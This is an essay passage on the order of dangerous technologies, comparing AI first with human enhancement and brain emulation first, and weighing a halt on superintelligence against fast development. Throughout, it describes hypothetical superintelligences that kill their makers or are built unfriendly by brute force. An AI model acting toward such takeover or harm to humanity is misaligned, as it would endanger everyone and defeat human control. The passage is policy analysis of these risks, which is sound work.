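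In the 2014 book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the present world to be low compared with the step risk from AI. He concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad, partly because it would bring superintelligence sooner. He still thought a good superintelligence would reduce other dangers, but he gave much more weight to preparation than he had in 2003, when he wanted superintelligence as soon as it could be developed with care.

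*Superintelligence 27* records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign that any civilisation has spread among them, so some obstacle must usually prevent this. A superintelligence that killed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been. The obstacle is therefore probably not that kind of AI, and if it still lies ahead of humanity, other dangers deserve more attention. The obstacle could equally lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins. One reader added that a superintelligence might destroy a civilisation and then not colonise space.

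Economists have also questioned whether slowing down makes people safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a speed-up that affects every kind of technology equally. The speed-up shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. If a civilisation spends twenty years at each of ten stages, with a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe, its total risk is 18%. If it moves through the stages twice as fast, the total is 9.5%.

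This arithmetic applies to state risks. Going faster does not reduce the number of steps and may leave less time to prepare for each, which is presumably why Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat transition risk separately in their 2025 slides. Speeding up every technology equally also leaves their order unchanged, so the result is little help in deciding whether AGI, nanotechnology or enhancement should come first.

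### Changing the order

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. When he introduced the term in 2002, he thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any technology with large commercial potential. A single breach of a ban on something like self-copying nanobots could also be fatal. He thought it more realistic to influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Within nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had weapons.

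The principle has different implications for each of the three technologies. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom said that faster progress towards nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk, and he worried most about arms races and someone deliberately releasing self-copying machines. He expected human enhancement to reduce the risk. In AI, he thought the clearest gains would come from speeding up safety research. He argued that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would do more good than harm because the safety field was so much smaller.

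Yudkowsky gave another reason to want nanotechnology to arrive late. He argued that cheap nanocomputers would help people build an AI they did not understand, but he saw no reason the computers would help anyone build what he called a Friendly AI, one that would not choose to harm people.

Yudkowsky's chapter illustrates this with a hypothetical, well-run nanotechnology programme. A benign group of governments prevents accidents, builds defences against attack and restricts access to the most dangerous machines. Nanocomputers still spread widely, because they are among the easiest products to make and seem among the safest. Someone then uses them to build an unfriendly AI by brute force, and humanity dies even though the group handled nanotechnology perfectly.

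Since 2008, AI companies have trained powerful systems on ordinary chips without deeply understanding how those systems work. Nanocomputers would therefore add less to the danger than seemed likely then, though they could still let far more people build such systems.

The nanocomputer scenario resembles what Bostrom calls technology coupling. One technology may be a necessary step toward another, or the second may be such an obvious use of the first that somebody is bound to develop it. A planner who wants to speed up a good technology also has to judge the technologies that would come with it. If a safe form of nanotechnology would almost certainly lead to cheap nanocomputers, the planner has to consider the effects of those computers as well as the safety of the nanotechnology.

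Deciding what counts as protective can also be difficult. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help people keep up with AI, and others call them obviously offensive, because a company or government might use them to influence or dominate people. A shield against nuclear missiles could tempt its owner to strike first, even though it sounds defensive. He also suspects that these opinions follow fashion. Few people now would call building superintelligence a safety measure, but it could look like one in 2002, when many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence.

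Yudkowsky doubted that defences against nanotechnology would arrive in time, because attacking usually takes less sophistication than defending. Guns came centuries before bullet-proof vests, and no shield can yet stop a nuclear explosion. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann are more hopeful because they expect that engineers can simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it. During that gap, people could openly design a network of machines that detect and stop attacks, and many countries could agree to deploy it at the same time.

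AI might widen this gap. If it speeds up design a hundredfold but barely speeds up experiments, engineers will know what a nanoweapon could do long before one exists. But attackers would have the same extra years, and the network would be useless if they could hack it. Peterson and colleagues therefore put computer security first, and think it would help against AGI as well. Their plan does not depend on a superintelligence, so it would be useful whichever technology came first.

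### Enhancing people first

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that successful brain enhancement would make Friendly AI and other technologies easier to develop. But he doubted that anyone could put enhancement first if AI was naturally easier to achieve. He argued that a determined group with enough money can speed up a technology it favors, while slowing one down requires a majority. Stopping one tends to require everyone's cooperation, which he considered impossible to get.

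Yudkowsky now calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Adler's review, the book's central claim is that a superintelligence will have reason to kill everyone, will be able to, and so will do it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the halt to make some people much smarter, in the hope that they could solve a problem that today's researchers cannot.

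Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the same institute, makes a similar case with more attention to biology. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) he compares ways of producing many people who are exceptionally good at solving hard problems and favours genetic methods applied before birth. He hopes such people would reduce the danger from AGI.

One argument for enhancing human brains before building AGI is that an enhanced person starts with human feelings and loyalties, which an AI's designers would have to create. Another is that most engineers build something, watch it fail and improve it, but if the first superintelligence to go wrong kills everyone, its makers have to succeed at the first attempt. That requires foresight, which may be where enhanced ability would help most.

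Brain enhancement would help people build AI as well as make it safe. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the 2014 book, lists enhancement both as a route to superintelligence and as a preparation for it. Suppose that at the present pace AGI will take 10 years and the knowledge to make it safe will take 30. If enhanced researchers triple the speed of both, AGI arrives after 3.3 years and the safety knowledge after 10. AGI still comes first, so a world that builds it as soon as it can is no safer. But the pause needed to finish the safety work before building AGI falls from 20 years to under 7, and governments might agree to the shorter pause. Enhancement helps more if it speeds up safety work more than the rest of AI research, or if abler people are also more willing to wait.

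Cognitively enhanced researchers may not be more careful about building AGI. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2013 that being smarter is different from being more rational, and expected enhancement to do more harm than good. Many of the people now racing to build AGI are already extremely able, and some of them consider it very dangerous. Competition between companies and countries would push enhanced researchers to join the race too. Someone who chose embryos for high test scores would have no particular reason to expect patience or kindness as well.

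A bigger problem is that enhancement is slow. Researchers born through repeated embryo selection could not start work until about 2058, and a cautious programme would take about twenty years longer. A halt to AI development that began in 2027 would have to last at least 31 years to give them time to start. If the halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 53% chance of lasting that long. With a 5% annual chance of collapse, it would have a 20% chance. A halt that collapsed early might still give safety researchers useful time, but chips could improve in the meantime, so AI might advance very suddenly once work resumed.

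The plan would be far more practical if enhancement worked on adults, which gene therapy or implants might one day make possible. No method has yet produced a lasting rise in the general ability of healthy adults. Yudkowsky also used to worry that changing a brain far beyond its natural design could drive a person insane, and that regulators would forbid the experiments. A clever but unstable person who could build a self-improving AI would be dangerous in much the same way as the AI.

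### Emulation first

Bostrom weighed three reasons why emulations might be safer than AI of an unfamiliar design: people understand how human minds behave, emulations would inherit human values, and the change might be slower.

Bostrom found a reply to each argument for developing brain emulation first. A modified emulation's behavior would be much harder to predict than an unmodified one's, and careful designers could make an AI easier to understand than a brain. A copy good enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to preserve the original person's conscience, and human nature is not an ideal model. One reader of his book suggested emulating elephants, since they do not hunt or make war, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. A slower change would leave more time to react, but it would also make competing powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom thought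 was probably bad.

Emulation would also probably be followed by a second transition, because someone could still build an AI that surpassed the emulations. Emulations might manage that transition better than people could, because they could be numerous and fast, and so closer to the AI in ability. The group that made the first emulations might also have a long enough lead to develop AI without hurrying. Bostrom thought emulation would reduce the risk from the first transition, but was unsure whether it would reduce the total risk.

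Small changes in the estimated risks can reverse the conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI first carries a 20% risk, the transition to emulations 10%, and the later transition to AI another 10%. Emulation first then has a total risk of 19%, just below AI first. But suppose an effort to speed up emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, with a risk of 30%. If the chance of that exceeds about 9%, the effort does more harm than good. In 2015 Bostrom thought that mapping the connections of a human brain was fairly unlikely to lead to emulation and might push AI in a neuromorphic direction.

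Emulation makes most sense to people who doubt that today's humans can control a superintelligence and who worry less about neuromorphic AI and a second transition. They also have a reason to reverse Bostrom's original order. He argued in 2002 that nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence, with the main exception that it would help greatly if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading.

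### How much choice remains in 2026

Government action on nanotechnology now is unlikely to make it arrive before AGI. One company in Ottawa has placed a few carbon atoms at a time, while many forecasters expect AGI in the next decade or so. Brain emulation is not close either, since nobody has yet emulated any animal. The remaining decision is how fast to approach AGI, which determines whether any of the alternatives has time to arrive first.

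Slowing AI looks more feasible now than it did to Yudkowsky in 2008, when he wrote that the raw materials for AI were already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers. Today's leading systems need enormous data centres full of advanced chips, and few companies can supply what is needed to build them. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with an effective monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. He thinks a rival might need well over a decade to copy its technology. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China.

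Controls on chips would become less effective over time. Nielsen notes that small teams can often outperform a leading AI system a few years after a huge team built it. A limit on computing power that stopped dangerous systems in 2027 might therefore not stop them in 2035. A lasting halt would also have to restrict research on better methods, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

Governments would also have to want a halt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions in 2025–2026. He runs one of the companies that a halt would stop, but his complaint is more believable because it goes against his company's short-term interest.

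One argument in Bostrom's book against slowing AI too early is that society will prepare seriously only once a large effort to build superintelligence is under way. That effort now exists, so the argument gives little reason to keep developing AI at full speed.

People who agree about all these risks can still disagree about how long to wait. About 60 million people die each year, so nearly two billion would die during a halt until 2058, and a good superintelligence might have prevented some of those deaths. This gives people who care mainly about those alive today a strong reason to accept some extra risk for speed. The reason is much weaker for people who also count all future generations, because a few decades' delay would do those generations very little harm, while extinction would prevent them from existing.

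In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to advance quickly until people can build it, then pause briefly before using it fully. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop before it can be built, and for much longer. A brief pause would allow more safety tests, but it would end long before any enhanced child could grow up to help.
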